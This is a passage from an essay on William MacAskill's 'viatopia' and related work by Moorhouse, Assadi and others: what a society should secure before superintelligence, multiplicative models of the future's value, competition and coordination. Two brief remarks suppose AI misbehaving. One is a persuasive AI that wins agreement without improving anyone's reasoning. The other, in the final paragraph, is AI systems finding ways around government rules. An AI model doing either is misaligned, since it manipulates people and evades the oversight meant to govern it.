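MacAskill sees much merit in this approach but thinks it is not enough for the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will come at once. Society would have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. He likens Popper's engineer to a walker who always goes uphill. She may end up on a low hill because the way to a higher one leads down first.

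Popper could reply that his method does set priorities, since it puts the worst evils first, and that an engineered plague is an evil by anyone's standards. A piecemeal reformer would also want much of what MacAskill wants, such as safety and less poverty. The two would disagree about steps that solve no present problem. For example, a government might propose that every claim to resources in space should expire after twenty years. Nobody is suffering today for lack of such a law, so the reformer has no reason to hurry, but the law may be impossible to pass once powerful companies own asteroids. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) includes both space governance and explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open.

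In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), Stephen Cave, who directs an institute at Cambridge, still wants visions of utopia. He thinks averting disaster is not enough and proposes a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope". He asks how AI can help establish the conditions for human flourishing, which is close to MacAskill's question. The two may disagree more about whether ideals inspire or mislead people than about what to do next.

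### What to secure first

Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and material wealth. MacAskill applies the idea to societies. His societal primary goods would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. They could include material abundance, scientific and technological capability, gains from trade, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid war and other wasteful competition.

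MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible and help people reflect on their values. Over time, better arguments should win, and collective decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional and offers it only as an illustration.

MacAskill promised later essays on what a viatopia might look like in practice. Those he had published by late April 2026 included pieces on world government, an international project to develop advanced AI, the character of AI systems, and a global convention to govern the period when AI progress becomes explosive, according to Forethought's page *William MacAskill*. These subjects bear on who would make the decisions that viatopia postpones, and how.

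An essay from February concerns moral public goods, which many people want for moral reasons but few will pay for alone. Suppose a million people would each pay $5 to have a rainforest saved, and saving it costs $2 million. One person's $5 makes no difference, so each has a reason to keep her money, yet a $2 tax on everyone would leave them all better off by their own values. A society that relied only on individual spending would lose the forest, even though everyone wanted to save it. The example partly clarifies the vague condition that collective decisions should deliver what people value.

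### Why safety may not be enough

MacAskill begins his case for wanting more than survival by supposing that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it survives, its future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would add 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. This compares only the size of the two problems. MacAskill suspects that improving the future is harder than making survival more likely, and he claims only that the two are of roughly similar priority.

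MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue for the 10% figure in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the same series from August 2025. They describe a world of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered, and there is hardly any suffering, even among animals. Such a world could still contain a moral catastrophe that its inhabitants don't notice, just as most people in slave-owning societies did not notice theirs. Its people might treat conscious digital minds as property, or ban the most valuable experiences as today's governments ban drugs. They might also give the resources of other star systems to whoever gets there first.

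A simple model shows how one such flaw could matter so much. In it, the value of the future is the product of five factors, each between 0 and 1, such as happiness, freedom, diversity, the treatment of digital minds and the use of resources. If all five are at 0.9, the product is about 0.59. If one drops to 0.1, the product falls to about 0.07, although the average falls only from 0.9 to 0.74.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also calculate that if the five factors are independent and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the expected value of the future is about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% is worth about 0.48.

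Assuming the five factors are independent makes the model more pessimistic, because a society that is honest and careful about animals will probably be more careful than average about digital minds too. If all five factors always had the same value, the expected product would be one-sixth, more than five times as high as it is under independence. But this correction helps MacAskill's larger case, because it implies that a society's general ability to notice and correct mistakes matters more than getting any one question right in advance.

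### Who should accept the product

An advantage of a product over a weighted sum is that nobody has to find a common unit for happiness and freedom. If happiness is scored out of ten instead of one, every future's product becomes ten times larger and their order stays the same. People do have to agree on what counts as zero, and they still have to choose weights, which are now exponents. Suppose future A scores 0.9 for happiness and 0.4 for freedom, and B scores 0.6 and 0.7. B wins by 0.42 to 0.36. Someone who cares more about happiness could square that score before multiplying, and then A would win by about 0.32 to 0.25.

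Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best, and "easygoing" if it counts a wide range. Total utilitarianism is very fussy because it requires a civilisation to use almost all the resources it can reach for whatever produces the most well-being. Many religious and conservative views are fussy because wealth and technology may keep eroding the ways of life they value. An easygoing liberal who thinks abundance and freedom are nearly all that matters would reject valuing futures as a product of factors, or say that most of the factors will be high anyway. A value pluralist who thinks liberty and happiness cannot be ranked has to reject the product, because it ranks every pair of futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside but do not call them unreasonable.

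The two authors argue that a view on which value has an upper limit is not necessarily easy to satisfy, even though a civilisation might seem able to get close to the limit without using everything. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution would hardly bring the total closer to it, because the universe is so large. Each extra star system would therefore still add about as much value as the one before.

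Readers can test which kind of view they hold by asking whether they would rather humanity had a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction, or the happy world of a hundred billion people for certain. Most people would probably prefer the certain world. Anyone who does values it at more than 0.6, so for her it is already a viatopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious, and add that a person can hope for the gamble while thinking it wrong to take it on other people's behalf. They also suspect that people overrate futures that seem just within reach, much as someone expects a pay rise to make her happy and soon wants another.

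Even an easygoing person has a reason to care about more than extinction, because a stable dictatorship would be a disaster for her too. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that people can also affect the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent.

### Knowing whether a society is on track

A society cannot observe whether it is a viatopia, because MacAskill defines the term by the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign, and no such observer is available. Officials would therefore have to rely on proxies such as wealth, safety and the quality of public debate, which can become unreliable when someone pursues them hard.

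"Optionality" is especially hard to measure because the number of possible futures, like the number of options a person has, depends on which differences matter. A law that permits human cloning opens some futures and may close others. It is no easier to measure whether better arguments are winning. If the measure is how many people an argument persuades, a persuasive AI system can raise the number without improving anyone's reasoning. If a panel of experts grades the arguments, the target becomes agreement with the panel's own views.

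The items on the list also conflict. New technology can bring both abundance and new weapons, and arrangements that are hard to overturn leave fewer futures open. A government would have to weigh these goods against one another, as it would with the UN's dashboard.

MacAskill's best answer is that a waystation leaves room for error. Lost travellers can get a useful view without finding the highest hill, and a society that treats the list as provisional can change it when a measure goes wrong. This makes viatopia a less dangerous guide for people than a final goal. The advantage would disappear if someone turned the list into a score and told a superintelligence to maximise it.

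### People who do not want to wait

Postponing the question also has to be acceptable to people who think they already know the answer. *Better Futures* notes that on most religious views, the present world is a moral catastrophe because most people follow the wrong faith or none. Someone who believes this may think an open-ended debate about the good life prolongs the disaster. She and a utilitarian could agree on every fact about a society and still disagree about whether it was a viatopia, because they value its likely futures differently.

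Societal primary goods are not quite neutral either. Some communities do not want more technology, and some environmentalists would rather nobody had the means to settle other planets. A reader who replied to Forethought doubted that there was a "we" to have the discussion. The reader wrote that people would have had it by now if they were able to do so productively, and that expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian.

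MacAskill needs some way to decide when the reflection is over, even though he does not need a consensus on the final destination. He and Moorhouse expect people to keep disagreeing even after much more thought. So the reflection would probably end in bargaining or a vote, and somebody would have to choose the rule for it, which would have the same difficulties as other aggregation rules.

Waiting also has drawbacks. About 60 million people die each year, and a patient with an incurable disease may see little reason to delay AI that could save her. MacAskill partly addresses this objection by dropping the "long" from the long reflection. Superintelligence could do so much of the thinking that the process might not take many years, and he considers it unwise to assume that it must.

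An aligned superintelligence might be better than humans at working out what humanity should want, but people could not leave everything to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some challenges arrive, and some opportunities close, before such help is available. People would also first have to choose what to ask for and whose values the system should consult.

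### Arrangements that nobody can easily overturn

The last condition on MacAskill's list is the hardest on dissenters. If a society protects free debate so firmly that no majority can abolish it, a citizen who wants a religious state can never get one. If it forbids anyone to claim another star system during the reflection, a group that wants to leave now must stay.

MacAskill's answer is to make a process permanent but not its result. In a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he used the American Constitutional Convention as an analogy. The distinction is useful because someone who loses a debate this year can reopen it next year, which a fixed goal would prevent.

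But the delegates of 1787 also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that rule until then. Enslaved people had no delegates. A process can therefore make a grave wrong hard to correct, and the people it harms most may have had no part in designing it. Digital minds, children and people not yet born could be in that position at a convention on superintelligence. Expiry dates would help, because the founders' mistakes would come up for renewal without anyone having to win a campaign to repeal them.

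One of MacAskill's readers proposed going further, with "viatopia all the way down", in which society never gives a final answer and always stays open to improvement. This would prevent any side from winning for ever, but it would still be a substantive choice. A utilitarian who wants happy lives in every galaxy would regard a universe that humanity left empty during an endless debate as almost a total loss.

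### Whether humanity can choose at all

All of this assumes that humanity can decide where it is going. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers the possibility that it can't. Assadi, who has written with MacAskill on the limits of existential risk, defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

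The rise of agriculture is his main historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have chosen farming. But farming fed more people from the same land, and larger groups tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

Digital minds could go through something similar much faster, because they would be easy to copy and modify. Those that worked hardest would spread, and in an extreme case suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they might stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them compete. Assadi also draws on Hanson's work on space, where settlers who use all their resources to reach the next star could gradually crowd out those who use some for anything else.

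Assadi names three conditions that could prevent this, and finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of them. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination between states could achieve the same by agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore its competitors. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding when the others have failed, the chance that none holds is 12.5%. For that figure to fall below 1%, each condition would need a chance of about 79%. These figures are minimums for the risk that competition decides the future, because a world government could exist and still let that happen.

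There is some evidence, however, that societies are free to make choices that leave them less competitive. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and would probably make them more competitive, and these countries have survived. Assadi thinks this freedom may be temporary. People today are far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate inefficient customs. Both could change if growth stopped. He argues that people should not be confident they will get to choose their future, though he does not claim that an unchosen future would be bad.

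MacAskill's list already includes the ability to avoid wasteful competition. If Assadi is right, the other items depend on it, because a society cannot keep its options open while its rivals are closing them. Each of Assadi's conditions also has a drawback. Under a world government, dissenters would have nowhere to go. Strong defences would protect a community that wanted to live differently, but they would also protect a dictator who kept his people from leaving.

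Coordination by agreement looks best for dissenters, and it sometimes works. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. They enforced these rules themselves. Rival states find it harder to check on each other, though Assadi suggests new technology could let them prove they were keeping a promise without revealing military secrets.

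Hanson fears that only an intrusive world government could stop irreversible change, and Assadi doubts that humanity could steer without a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defence. Both problems would ease if states let most of life change as usual and agreed to delay only a handful of decisions, such as permanent claims in space or the creation of billions of digital minds. A ten-year ban on permanent claims in space would take far less power to enforce than a thousand-year halt to irreversible change.

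### Markets under good rules

Defenders of markets can argue that no new arrangement is necessary. On this view, governments should keep any one company or superintelligence from dominating, tax activities that harm outsiders, and redistribute income. People's own choices could then shape the future without anybody having to describe it in advance. Under Assadi's definition, such competition need not produce an evolutionary future, because people would have set it up deliberately and for a purpose.

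Economists have proved that under ideal conditions, a competitive market reaches an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. This guarantee is weak, because an outcome where one person owns everything and eight billion people own nothing is also efficient: the owner would lose whatever she gave them. A second theorem shows that, with the right transfers beforehand, a market can reach any efficient outcome, including a very good one. But which outcome it reaches then depends on the transfers, and a society has to decide how large they should be, which requires much the same judgment about inequality as a social welfare function.

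The proposal has an advantage over newer ones, since governments have long experience with taxes, benefits and competition law. But it is unclear whether these tools would still work after superintelligence arrives. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would have no wages and would depend entirely on government transfers. The government would also need to be able to tax and break up companies whose AI systems might be much better than its own at finding ways around the rules.
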